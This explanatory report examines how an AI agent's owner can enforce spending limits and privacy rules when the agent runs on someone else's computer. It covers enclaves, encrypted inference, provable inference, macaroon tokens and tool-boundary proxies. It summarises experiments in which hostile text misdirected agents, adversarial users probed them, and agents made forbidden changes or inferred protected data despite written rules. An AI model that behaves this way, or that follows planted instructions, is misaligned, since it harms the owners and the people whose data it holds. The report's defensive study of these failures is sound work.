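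Online accounts help prevent piracy when the customer needs the seller's servers. Someone with a pirated copy of a single-player game has the whole game, but in a multiplayer game, the opponents, the rankings and often much of the content come through the publisher's servers, and the publisher can block pirates from using them. This also makes paying customers dependent on the seller, and Zhang notes that they can permanently lose access to their purchases if a service closes.

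The law supports all these methods. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 prohibits circumventing the technical protection on copyrighted works and supplying tools whose main purpose is to do so. Under this law, a court ordered an American magazine to stop publishing the program that broke CSS, but Biddle and colleagues report that it spread around the world on websites, in newsgroups and even on T-shirts. The law had more effect on companies with something to lose. In 2009, for instance, a US court stopped RealNetworks from selling a program that copied DVDs to a computer. Biddle and colleagues expected the darknet to be less of a threat to goods sold to corporations, because corporations mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks.

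Denuvo's lawsuit of September 2026 shows both effects. According to VGC, Denuvo sued an unidentified person or group in California under the DMCA over 26 games, asking for damages and an order covering any past, present or future game. The defendant replied online that everything would "continue as normal". *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reported that all of Denuvo's attempts to identify the defendant had failed by late November. But in September, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) reported that another group had announced it was closing down after Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, asked the court for help identifying the defendant.

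### From protected films to agents

Unlike a leaked film, which people can watch without any further help from the studio, an agent usually continues to depend on its owner. The furniture maker's agent may need a model the maker pays for by the month, a credential merchants recognise and a card the maker's bank will honour. If a host removes the 500-euro limit, the maker can cancel all three, much as a games publisher can close an account. The host may keep a copy of the software, but it can no longer spend the maker's money. The maker has to notice the problem first, though, and cancelling doesn't undo orders already placed or recover an address already copied. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the host can also keep using the model for its own purposes.

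The darknet argument applies less directly to the maker's data. Biddle and colleagues limited it to works distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and excluded industrial and personal secrets. The maker gives a customer's address to a single delivery firm that it can name and, if necessary, sue. One known recipient is far less likely to leak the address than at least one of a million users. A larger danger is that many owners might use the same harness or type of protected computer. One break could then expose all their agents, as one break exposed the films on DVDs. The cable companies' experience suggests giving each agent its own credential with a low limit, so that a break on one host does little damage elsewhere.

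A lock that only delays exposure can still protect some of the maker's secrets. The most the maker would pay for a load of oak needs to stay secret only until the deal closes, so a lock that held for a week might be enough. But a customer's address stays sensitive for as long as the customer lives there, and the spending limit has to hold on every order.

Anti-circumvention law may not help much either. The DMCA prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, and copyright doesn't cover facts such as a street address. If the delivery firm broke the encryption on the address, the maker would probably have to rely on privacy law or a contract. A long set of instructions written by the maker might qualify for copyright, but a rule against spending more than 500 euros probably wouldn't.

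Rules about conduct are also harder to specify than rules about copying. Biddle and colleagues give "play once" and "use computer program for one hour" as typical licence terms, and a machine can count plays and hours. Even so, DRM systems have often prevented lawful uses, such as the backup copies and research that Zhang mentions. Whether a use counts as backup or research depends on the person's purpose as well as on what they do with the file. The maker's spending limit resembles a DRM licence term, but software can't reduce the maker's ban on misleading sellers to a count.

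Breaches of such a rule are also harder to notice. When pirates crack a game, they advertise the copy, so the publisher usually finds out quickly. If a host altered the maker's agent so that it misled timber merchants, the agent's messages might look much like any other buyer's, and the maker might learn of the change only when a merchant complained.

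## Running an agent on a computer its owner does not control

An ordinary computer has to decrypt an agent to run it, so encryption alone can't protect the agent from whoever controls the computer. Computer scientists worked on this problem in the 1990s, long before agents contained language models. Some looked for ways to run a program without decrypting it. Others designed hardware that even its buyer couldn't open. Both approaches now work with language models, but the hardware approach requires far less computation.

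### Mobile agents and malicious hosts

In the 1990s, a mobile agent was a program that moved from one computer to another to do a job for its owner. Connections were slow and often unavailable, so it could make sense to send a program to a large database and have it search there. *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* (Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán) also mentions people with portable computers, who could send out an agent, disconnect, and collect the results later.

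They observe that an owner who runs an agent on someone else's computer "loses all control over the code and data of the agent". The host can take the code apart, read the data and alter either. It can also run the agent repeatedly on different inputs and watch what it does. One of their examples is a shopping agent that carries the highest price its owner will pay, which a seller would want to know. Another agent carries the details of several credit cards because sellers may accept different ones, and it should reveal only the card it uses.

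Wilhelm and colleagues point out that a program on its owner's computer runs as written, doesn't run twice unless the owner starts it twice, and has a reasonably reliable clock. People rarely notice that they rely on this, but an agent's owner can't count on any of it when the agent runs on someone else's computer.

A visiting agent could also harm its host. *On Mobile Code Security*, by Hefeeda and Bhargava, describes the main security problems of mobile agents as protecting the host and the visiting agent from each other. Protecting the host turned out to be much easier. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, the author of a program attaches a mathematical proof that it follows the host's safety policy, for example that it never touches memory outside its own area. Producing the proof may be hard, but the host can check it quickly and doesn't have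 to trust the author. If someone alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still follows the policy.

With inlined monitors, which Schneider developed with Úlfar Erlingsson, the host rewrites the visiting program before running it and inserts a check ahead of each sensitive step, so the host doesn't need a proof. In a related approach, Java checked that a visiting program's code was properly formed, then used a component called the Security Manager to limit what the program could reach.

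These methods worked because the checker ran on the protected party's own computer. The host could examine the whole program in advance, keep the monitor out of the program's reach and stop the program at any time, as Schneider's theory requires. The policies were also fairly simple, such as a ban on opening certain files. An agent's owner who wants protection from a host has none of these advantages.

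### Computing with encrypted functions

In 1998, Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin showed how to keep an agent's secrets from its host without tamper-resistant hardware, at least for programs that calculate a polynomial. Many researchers had believed such hardware was necessary. In Sander and Tschudin's scheme, the owner encrypts the function and sends it to the host, the host evaluates the encrypted function on its own data, and the owner decrypts the answer.

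Suppose the most the maker will pay for x oak boards, in euros, is

f(x) = 40x − x²

and the maker wants to keep the coefficients, 40 and −1, secret. It encrypts them with a scheme that lets anyone add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one, without decrypting anything. If E(m) is the encryption of m, then

E(m) ⊕ E(n) = E(m + n)

k ⊙ E(m) = E(km)

The agent carries E(40) and E(−1) to a merchant who has ten boards for sale. The merchant's computer calculates

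(10 ⊙ E(40)) ⊕ (100 ⊙ E(−1)) = E(400 − 100) = E(300)

and sends back the result. The maker decrypts it, gets 300, and can accept an offer of 280 euros. The merchant's computer has done the arithmetic without revealing either coefficient to the merchant, who knows only that the function has a term in x and a term in x².

However, the merchant can't read the answer either, so the agent can't close the deal immediately. If the agent could announce its limit, the merchant could also run it for five boards, learn that the limit was 175 euros, and work out both coefficients from the two answers. Sander and Tschudin also proposed a way for an agent to sign an order on a host's computer without exposing its owner's signing key. Signed permission tokens now address that problem differently.

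Christian Cachin, Jan Camenisch and colleagues extended the approach in 2000 from polynomials to practically any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, but the answer still went only to the owner. In 2001, Cachin, Camenisch and two other colleagues argued that if the host is to receive any output, the owner must partly trust a third party, because otherwise nothing limits how often the host runs the program.

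The third party's only job is to decrypt keys for the host. The agent carries a scrambled version of the function and a pair of encrypted keys for each binary digit of the host's input, one key for 0 and one for 1. The host asks the third party to decrypt the key that matches each digit. The third party decrypts only one key from each pair, so the host can evaluate the function on only one input. The keys look random, so the third party learns nothing about the calculation. But it has to be online when the agent runs, and it must not collude with the host, since together they could decrypt every key.

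Obfuscation would avoid the need for a third party. It means scrambling a program so that a host can run it and see the results but learn nothing else from the code. In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. They constructed programs that output a secret when their input is a program that behaves the same way they do. Anyone with a scrambled copy can get the secret by feeding the copy to itself, but someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs has practically no chance of writing a program that works.

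This result rules out a universal obfuscator that hides everything except a program's inputs and outputs. It doesn't show that any particular useful program is impossible to hide, since the programs in the proof are artificial. It also doesn't affect Sander and Tschudin's scheme, in which the host never sees a readable output. Cryptographers have since constructed general obfuscators with a weaker guarantee, that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equally long programs that do the same thing. These are still far too slow for a language model. Encryption also can't stop the host from turning the machine off.

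### Encrypted language models

In 2009, Craig Gentry constructed the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which allows any number of additions and multiplications on encrypted data. In principle, a host can use such a scheme to run a language model on an encrypted prompt. The maker would encrypt its instructions and the customer's address, and only the maker could read the model's reply.

In practice this is very slow, mainly because the computer has to keep refreshing the encrypted numbers. In the scheme that current systems use, an encrypted number can go through only a limited series of multiplications before it needs a refresh, and refreshing takes far longer than any other step. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, used settings that allow 13 successive multiplications between refreshes. One refresh took 0.37 seconds on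 an NVIDIA H100, a processor widely used for AI. GPT-2 small needed 1,072 refreshes to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. Those refreshes took about 395 of the 544 seconds spent on the token. Before Kanpak and Unat optimised the system, a token took 4,715 seconds.

GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) use Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model that is more capable but still small.

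| System | Model | Work done under encryption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Processing a prompt with 128 private tokens | 22 to 41 seconds on eight processors |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Producing one token | Under 100 seconds |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | Producing one token with the owner offline | 544 seconds |

At 100 seconds a token, a 150-token email to a timber merchant would take about four hours. The owner's computer would also have to stay connected because, as Kanpak and Unat explain, Yu and colleagues' system doesn't choose the next token under encryption. Kanpak and Unat's own system does, so the owner can send a prompt and go offline. But they estimate that with Llama-3-8B, refreshing alone would take about 26 minutes per token, even with only 32 tokens of context.

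Encrypted computation is quickly getting faster. An earlier system took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a small model that analyses text, while a newer one by You and colleagues took 24.6 seconds on a single processor. But an agent may read tens of thousands of tokens while comparing suppliers, so encrypted agents remain impractical for ordinary purchasing.

The systems that Yu and colleagues and Kanpak and Unat built would leave gaps even if they were fast. Both hide the prompt from the host but not the model, whose weights the host holds in readable form. Both also assume that the host performs the calculation correctly and only tries to learn from what it sees, so the encryption wouldn't reveal that a marketplace had substituted a cheaper model.

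The host also can't read the reply, so it can't send an order until the maker has decrypted it. This suits the 500-euro limit quite well, because each proposed order returns to the maker's server, where the harness can check it. But the host then supplies only computing power, and the maker still enforces the limit on its own server.

### Sealed computers and enclaves

Wilhelm and colleagues held that nobody can enforce a rule on another party's computer without trusted, tamper-proof hardware. They designed a sealed computer that a host would buy and connect to its own machines. The sealed computer generates a private key and never reveals it, even to the host. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. An agent's owner checks the certificate and encrypts the agent with that public key, so the host can load the agent into the sealed computer but can't decrypt it.

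If a shopping agent carries several credit cards, a host that could start it afresh might obtain a second card number, even if the agent's memory stays secret. The sealed computer therefore needs a fairly accurate clock and a little permanent storage. The clock lets the agent expire after a few days, and until then the storage holds a record that it has already run.

Current processors have a version of this built in. An enclave is an area of memory that the processor encrypts and closes to all other software on the machine, including that of the company running the machine. A confidential virtual machine is an enclave large enough to hold an operating system and its programs, and processors such as the H100 can extend this protection to an AI model's calculations. Streaming services already rely on protected hardware in customers' devices when sending their highest-quality video.

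Before sending an agent to an enclave, its owner can use attestation to find out what is running there:

1. The owner sends a random number, so that the host can't answer with an old report.
2. The processor signs a report containing that number, a hash of the software in the enclave, and a public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave.
3. The owner checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of the software it approved.
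4. If everything matches, the owner encrypts the agent's secrets for the enclave and sends them.

The maker's secrets might be a payment credential and a customer's address. If the marketplace had removed the 500-euro check from the harness, the hash would be different and the maker would send nothing. If the hash matches, the maker sends the secrets and, unlike with HP's sticky policies, the decrypted data stays inside software the maker has approved until that software sends it out.

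### Omega's separate policy engine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a platform for AI agents built from confidential virtual machines and an H100 GPU. Omega places many agents in one virtual machine, partly because a separate one for each agent took about 18 seconds to start. Its software runs at three levels of privilege. A small monitor at the highest level verifies the other software as it loads. The software that manages agents and checks their actions runs at the second level, and the agents and the language model run at the lowest.

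A user first obtains an attestation report covering the main processor, the H100 and Omega's own software, and sets up an encrypted connection. The user then submits a task with a policy. Omega records hashes of the agent's code, the model, the input, the policy and the result, and returns a signed report with the answer. The maker could therefore check afterwards which model had handled its order and under which policy. Bodea and colleagues verified the attestation protocol with an automated prover, assuming that the hardware works correctly.

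They state that the protected hardware "cannot directly control agent behavior". An enclave keeps the cloud company out, but an agent inside it could still send a customer's address to the wrong firm. Omega therefore has a separate policy engine, outside the agent's reach, which examines every call to a tool or another agent and either forwards it or returns an error. In its policy language, the maker's spending limit could look like this:

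allow_order :- functionIs("order") ∧ le(argVal("price"), 500)

The rule allows a call to the "order" function if the price in the call is 500 or less. If a merchant's system accepted only a product number, the engine could not apply the rule because the call would not include a price. A policy can also cap the number of calls or require the user's approval. A list of permitted recipients would cover the first half of the maker's address rule.

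Bodea and colleagues tested the engine against five kinds of attack that use hostile text to misdirect an agent. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without a policy and in none with one, though stopping one kind depended on a person refusing to confirm the action. The researchers knew the attacks when they wrote the policies, so an owner who has to guess what might go wrong should expect a policy to stop fewer attacks.

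The engine was better at blocking harmful actions than at getting the agent back to its task. The strongest model tested made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts under normal conditions and 71% when hostile text was present. Turning on the policy raised the second figure to 81%, because the error messages helped the model correct itself. The weakest model reached only 27% with the policy on.

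The protection adds little overhead compared with encrypted computation. An agent's turn took on average 7% longer than in an ordinary virtual machine and 36% longer than in a container, a lighter way of separating programs. A policy check took 39.8 milliseconds, while the model took about 1.67 seconds to respond. Attesting the platform, the model and the agent took about 25 seconds in total, but Omega can reuse most of that work.

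These measurements come from a prototype that didn't yet include the isolation between privilege levels or the verified start-up. The researchers estimate from a separate measurement that the isolation would add at most 0.03%. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes another system for running language models in attested enclaves, also reports that attestation adds no overhead to a model's responses. Its baseline is a confidential virtual machine, so the comparison excludes any overhead from the enclave itself.

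### Where attestation stops

A matching hash shows that the expected software is running, but not that it behaves well. Omega assumes that a component behaves as expected once its hash has passed. If the maker approved a harness with a faulty spending check, the enclave would protect that faulty check from tampering too. For the maker's fourth rule, attestation can show that the host hasn't swapped or retrained the model, but not how honest the model is.

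A host can also refuse to run the agent, cut its connection or delay its messages until an offer has expired. Omega doesn't defend against this, and its formal proof doesn't cover availability. Suppose the delivery firm kept the address only in an enclave whose software would erase it under the 30-day deletion rule. If the firm switched the machine off on day 29, the software couldn't erase the address, but nobody could read it while the key stayed in the enclave. The address has to leave the enclave eventually, though, because the driver needs it to deliver the wardrobe.

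False information is harder to deal with. An encrypted connection lets an agent in an enclave confirm that a message came from its owner's bank and that nobody changed it on the way. But much of what an agent reads on a marketplace comes from the marketplace itself. If the marketplace hid the cheapest timber merchants from its listings, the maker's agent would still run exactly as written and stay under 500 euros, but it would pay too much.

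The owner also has to trust the chip maker, as Wilhelm and colleagues acknowledged of their own design. They still considered this an improvement, because a manufacturer would know more about security than most hosts, have a reputation to protect and gain nothing directly from a faulty product. They also expected a few hundred manufacturers and millions of hosts, so manufacturers would be much easier for inspectors to supervise. Omega depends on just two manufacturers, AMD and NVIDIA. This makes supervision easier still, but an owner has few alternatives if either company's protection fails.

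Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated the protections in current processors. Intel and AMD have responded that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks. Omega's threat model also excludes them, along with attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

This exclusion is serious for an agent on a host's computer, because the host has the machine. As with retraining, the risk is probably smaller with a large cloud company than with a marketplace that keeps its own servers. Wilhelm and colleagues expected physical attacks and proposed seals, continuous video surveillance and surprise inspections. They thought a determined host might still succeed, so they aimed to make an attack cost more than it would bring in. That may be enough to protect one furniture maker's price limit, but a marketplace running thousands of agents could spread the cost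 of an attack over all of them.

### Proving which model ran

A cryptographic proof of inference can show which model produced a reply without relying on a chip maker. The model's operator first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without listing them. With each reply, the operator supplies a proof that the committed model produced that text from that prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. A proof would also expose a marketplace that had retrained its copy of the maker's model, because the new weights wouldn't match the commitment.

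*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves the output of models with about 32 billion parameters, exactly and for every token. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Proving a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost 6.4 cents at public prices. If the maker's agent made 50 such requests while buying a load of oak, the proofs would cost about $3.20 and take about 77 minutes of computing. That is affordable for a 500-euro order, but the computing time is slow for a negotiation.

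The proof covers a modified version of the model. Rounding in ordinary AI calculations can vary with the hardware and how requests are grouped, so two untampered runs may produce different text. Solberg replaces these calculations with exact whole-number arithmetic. In one test, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. On two standard benchmarks, two modified models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. An operator would have to use the modified model to serve customers as well as to produce proofs.

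Each of Solberg's proofs also reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model, so the system suits open models. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, keeps the weights hidden. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion per token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. Solberg notes that a FlashProve proof checks one token by default and that the system accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. The maker could then lose the end of a message, where the agent had asked for the customer's address to be deleted.

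Neither system hides the prompt from the host, which has to read it to run the model. A proof would still be valid if the marketplace had left the maker's rules out of the prompt or inserted false prices, so the maker would have to check the prompt itself to find out. A proof also can't stop a message that the host has already sent, so it could help prevent a bad purchase only if the merchant or the maker's bank waited for a valid proof before acting on the order.

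## Signed permissions checked by the receiving system

An owner may not need to control the host's computer if the party receiving the agent's requests will refuse the wrong ones. The maker's bank is an obvious candidate, because it already checks every payment and would be in trouble if it paid out money the maker hadn't authorised. The maker could give its agent a signed statement of the agent's limits, which the agent would present with each request. The receiving service would refuse anything outside those limits. A dishonest host could rewrite the agent's instructions, retrain its model or delete the spending check from its harness, but the bank would still refuse payments over 500 euros.

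Passwords and access keys are poorly suited to this, because whoever has one can usually do everything the account allows. If the maker's agent gives its key to a second agent so that the second agent can buy hinges, that agent can also buy a van. The maker needs a credential that an agent can restrict before passing it on, without asking the bank for a new one. Nobody who receives the credential after that should be able to remove the restrictions.

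### Macaroons

In 2014, Arnar Birgisson, Úlfar Erlingsson and four colleagues, most of them at Google, published a design for such a credential. They called it a macaroon, after the cookies that websites use to recognise visitors. Erlingsson had earlier developed inlined monitors with Schneider. A macaroon is a short list of restrictions followed by a seal. The seal is a keyed hash, a fingerprint computed from the list and a secret key. Only someone with the key can compute the seal, and nobody can work out the key from the seal.

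Suppose the maker's bank issued macaroons. The bank keeps a secret root key, K, and gives the maker a token with the identifier id, meaning "payments from this account". If H(k, x) is the keyed hash of x under the key k, the first seal is

s₀ = H(K, id)

To add a restriction, a holder uses the current seal as the key for the next one:

sᵢ = H(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the text of the new restriction. The holder then passes on the identifier, all the restrictions so far and the new seal, but not the old seal. The maker adds its spending limit and hands the token to its agent. The agent delegates the purchase of fittings to a second agent, which in turn has a third agent place the order:

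| Holder | Restriction added before it receives the token | Seal it holds | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | None | s₀ = H(K, id) | Whatever the account allows |
| The maker's agent | c₁: at most 500 euros a payment | s₁ = H(s₀, c₁) | 500 euros |
| The fittings agent | c₂: at most 200 euros a payment | s₂ = H(s₁, c₂) | 200 euros |
| The ordering agent | c₃: payments to one named seller only | s₃ = H(s₂, c₃) | 200 euros, to that seller |

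When the ordering agent asks the bank to pay 180 euros, it sends id, c₁, c₂, c₃ and s₃. The bank starts from K, recomputes all four seals in order and compares the last one with s₃. If they match, it checks the payment against each restriction and pays only if all of them hold. A 180-euro payment to the named seller goes through, but a 240-euro payment fails c₂.

The ordering agent can't get around this by editing the token. If it changes 200 to 400, the bank computes a different seal. To remove c₂ altogether, it would have to compute H(s₁, c₃), and it never received s₁. It can add a restriction reading "at most 1,000 euros", with a perfectly valid seal, but the payment must still satisfy the other two, so the limit stays at 200. If A₀ is the set of payments the original token allows and Cᵢ is the set that meets restriction i, the ordering agent's authority is

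A₃ = A₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃

and adding another set to an intersection can never make it larger.

This limits only what later holders can do. The maker's agent still has s₁, so a marketplace that hosts the agent and copies its memory could make payments of up to 500 euros. The macaroon also doesn't limit the total, so ten payments of 200 euros would each pass. The maker can cap the total only if the bank keeps a running balance, like the pre-paid credit in Park and Sandhu's model.

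Birgisson and colleagues also let a restriction require fresh approval from a third party. The maker could restrict its token to work only with a confirmation from the maker's own server, issued within the last five minutes, that the permission still stands. The maker could then withdraw the permission by stopping the confirmations. However, its agent would also be unable to pay whenever the server was down.

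Checking a macaroon requires the root key, which suits a bank that issues and checks its own tokens. A timber merchant couldn't check one unless the bank shared the key, which would also let the merchant create new tokens. Biscuit, a later open-source format, uses digital signatures instead of keyed hashes, so anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the whole chain.

### Payment mandates

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025 with more than 60 partner companies. It applies signed permissions, called mandates, to shopping. If the buyer is present, the agent assembles a basket and the buyer signs a cart mandate for those goods at that price. If the buyer signed for 420 euros of oak and the merchant tried to charge 460, the charge wouldn't match the signed price.

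If the buyer is away, the agent relies on an intent mandate that the buyer signed in advance. A third document, the payment mandate, shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

The intent mandate is the closest to the maker's rules and the hardest to check. In the first version of the protocol, it described the purchase in ordinary language, with an expiry time and optional fields for particular merchants and products. Software can check a product number against a list, but a description like "seasoned oak, good enough for a wardrobe door" has to be interpreted, and the merchant interpreting it has an interest in making the sale. AP2 lets a merchant ask the buyer for confirmation when it isn't sure that its goods fit the request. This is sensible, but it means the buyer has to take part in a purchase the agent was supposed to handle for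 them.

A mandate also gives the buyer, the merchant and the bank a signed record of what the buyer agreed to, but who pays for a wrong purchase depends on their contracts.

### Tokens for tools and other agents

Outside payments, most designs start from OAuth, the standard that lets a person give one app access to their account on another. Under OAuth, the app receives a token listing what it may do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools, bases its authorization on OAuth. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues note in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) that extensions to OAuth can add finer detail to a token or exchange it for one that works at a single service. These extensions help when the service that issues tokens knows the agent's assignment and every receiving system can apply the resulting permissions. In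 practice, an agent asked to summarise one engineering project may hold a credential that lets it read many projects.

In *Agent Identity Framework*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, Sharif (2026) argues that OAuth identifies the registered application and not the agent running inside it. Two agents in the same application so look alike in the records, and cancelling the application's access stops both. Sharif would give each running agent a signed "passport" that a service can verify offline, and have the agent sign every operation. A delegation chain would show each grant of authority from the person to the final service.

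Few receiving systems today could verify the signature on an agent's permissions. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers in April 2026 and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity verification, no message signing and no protection against someone resending an old message.

*Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) borrows from internet routing, where networks announce which addresses they can reach. A route origin authorization is a signed statement of which network may announce a given block of addresses. AgentROA instead uses a signed envelope, created at the start of a session, that lists what an agent may do. As with a macaroon, a downstream agent may narrow the envelope but not expand it. Each delegation adds a signed receipt, and a gateway outside the agent checks every action against the envelope and issues a receipt for its decision.

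The gateway can sit in front of a tool, between a company's internal services, or at the point where traffic leaves the owner's network. A gateway on the maker's own network does much the same job as a check in the harness, and the maker can rely on it. A gateway in front of the merchant's order system would still work when the agent runs somewhere else, but the merchant has to install it. Routing has the same weakness, since each network's operator decides whether to reject announcements that contradict the signed statements.

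Internet-Drafts last at most six months unless someone renews them. Michalak last revised AgentROA on April 15, 2026, and the IETF now lists it as expired.

### Rules fetched at the start of a session

Morrison's draft *Policy Provision and Governance Inheritance from an Organisational Identity Substrate* (2026, revised in October) describes an agent that carries the identity of the person it works for and uses it to fetch their organisation's rules when a session starts. The software running the agent retrieves a handbook, a list of standard procedures, a set of machine-readable rules and an address for audit records. If any part of this fails, the session doesn't begin.

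The handbook is only advice for the agent and the person. The machine-readable rules, which Morrison calls enforcement gates, apply to each use of a tool. A gate can block the action, pause it until the person confirms, or let it through and record it. If several gates apply, the most restrictive one takes precedence.

The maker couldn't express its first rule using Morrison's minimum set of tests, which lets a gate match the name of a tool, a file path, part of a command or the number of arguments, but not check whether a price exceeds 500. An organisation may define extra tests, but the draft recommends that software ignore the ones it doesn't understand. If a gate blocked calls where the tool is "order" and the amount is over 500, software that ignored the second test would block every order, which is safe but would leave the maker's agent unable to buy anything.

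These gates also run in the harness. When the maker runs the harness, fetching the rules at the start avoids the problem Truong and colleagues found with agents that never looked for them. But a host that runs the harness can fetch the gates, report that it has done so, and leave them switched off. A signed token avoids this weakness because the bank checks it, but it covers only payments.

### NIST and the IETF

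US government work on the subject has concentrated on agents inside one organisation. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary of the NCCoE project by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the project isn't aimed at managing access for external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may be. The maker's agent is an external agent of this kind to a merchant it found this morning. An earlier NIST post, based on public comments on the project, argued that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades and advised building on existing standards. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on October 27, continued the series with principles for designers of these systems.

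Delegation came up repeatedly at IETF 127, held in San Francisco in November 2026. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of the working groups on OAuth and on the identity of running programs, and an exploratory session on agents' delegation and traceability. Part of the discussion was about what an OAuth identifier refers to. Standards writers haven't always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it, and the difference matters once an agent creates a helper that contacts a service.

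Flanagan separates identity from authority. Knowing which software sent a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it, and a service can establish that an agent has authority without knowing who granted it. With macaroons, for example, the bank checks a seal and some restrictions without needing to know which agent presented them.

Her main worry is privacy. An airline that reads a detailed delegation might learn about a passenger's medical condition, the most they will pay, and a job interview they are hiding from their employer. A timber merchant that can read "at most 500 euros" on a token knows it can ask that much for the oak. It would be better for the maker if only the bank could read the limit and the merchant learned just whether the payment went through. The merchant couldn't enforce a limit it can't read, so the bank would have to.

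### Testing a check at the tool boundary

Millstone and colleagues at Redpanda Data have measured how much an outside check helps. Their design, out-of-band policy enforcement, places a proxy between an agent and the systems it uses. The platform identifies the calling agent to the proxy, which looks up that agent's policy instead of reading limits from a token the agent presents. The agent therefore can't choose a more permissive policy. Redpanda uses a fuller version of this design in production.

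The proxy acts both before and after the receiving system does its work:

1. It translates the call into standard terms, such as "update this record", and decides whether to allow it, refuse it or hold it for approval.
2. It narrows a permitted request, for example by limiting a search to one project.
3. It removes records and fields from the reply that the agent shouldn't have, and masks sensitive text in what remains.

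The party responsible for the data sets the limit on what any agent may do. Whoever runs a particular agent can add restrictions but can't exceed that limit. Millstone and colleagues prove that this holds in their model under certain conditions, including that every call and reply passes through the proxy. Anderson required the same complete coverage of a reference monitor.

They wrote 71 tasks for simulated versions of Jira, which companies use to track projects, and ServiceNow, which they use for internal support. Four models attempted the tasks under various arrangements, for 3,621 trials in all. In the main comparison, every agent had six rules about handling data in its prompt, and some also had the proxy:

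| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| A protected value appeared word for word in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| The agent made a forbidden change | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| The agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
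| The agent did the permitted work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Written rules made the agents more discreet in their answers but did little to limit what they saw or changed. Some scenarios had many more tasks than others, so the researchers also calculated the effect with scenarios weighted equally. By that measure, the proxy reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.7 to 54.9.

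On 20 of the tasks, another model played a hostile user who changed tactics after each reply. Security failures still fell from 173 of 231 completed runs with rules alone to 2 of 227 when the proxy was added. Having a second model review the agent's answers was much less effective. In tests with one of the four models, the failure rate was 58.6% with the reviewer, which saw an answer only after the agent had read the data or made the change.

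The share of requests fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9% on tasks the researchers chose because they would trigger the policy. In twelve of the 71 tasks, the requested operation was forbidden or needed approval, so an agent behind the proxy couldn't complete it. The proxy was supposed to leave only five tasks unchanged. Agents completed those in 90% of trials, but five tasks are too few to show how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work. AI models graded the results in the last two rows of the table, and a second grader gave somewhat lower figures with the same pattern.

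Some information still got out. Across 1,065 trials with the full proxy, four answers contained a protected email address that the proxy had kept from the model but the agents had inferred from details they could see. In another trial, the proxy hid a protected field, but the number of records in the replies revealed the protected fact. Millstone and colleagues conclude that other information may still depend on a value after it is removed from one reply. If the maker's agent withheld a customer's street but sent the delivery firm the customer's surname and village, the firm could probably find the house.

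A fault in the simulated systems affected 116 trials, but excluding them changed the main result only slightly, to 40.5 points. The tests didn't cover spending totals, long waits for human approval, or the part of the design that caps a number in a request, so they provide no direct evidence about the maker's 500-euro limit. They show fairly convincingly that a check outside the model can stop actions that the same rules don't stop when written in a prompt.

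### What a receiving system can't check

A service can refuse only the requests it receives. A timber merchant who has known the maker for ten years may let the agent order on account and invoice at the end of the month. The bank then receives no payment request when the agent places the order, so the agent never presents the 500-euro token. The fourth rule is even harder to enforce this way, because the agent can send a seller a misleading message without asking anyone for permission.

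The issuer and the checker must also interpret a restriction the same way. "At most 200 euros" might or might not include tax and delivery. The bank sees only the total, while the merchant's order form may have a price field that leaves both out. A cautious checker rejects any token with a restriction it can't interpret, so tokens with unusual conditions will tend to fail at services that don't recognize them. Tools also often don't describe their data well enough for detailed rules. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers, of which only 234, or about 13%, declared the structure of their replies. Someone would have to write and maintain descriptions for the rest before their replies could be filtered.

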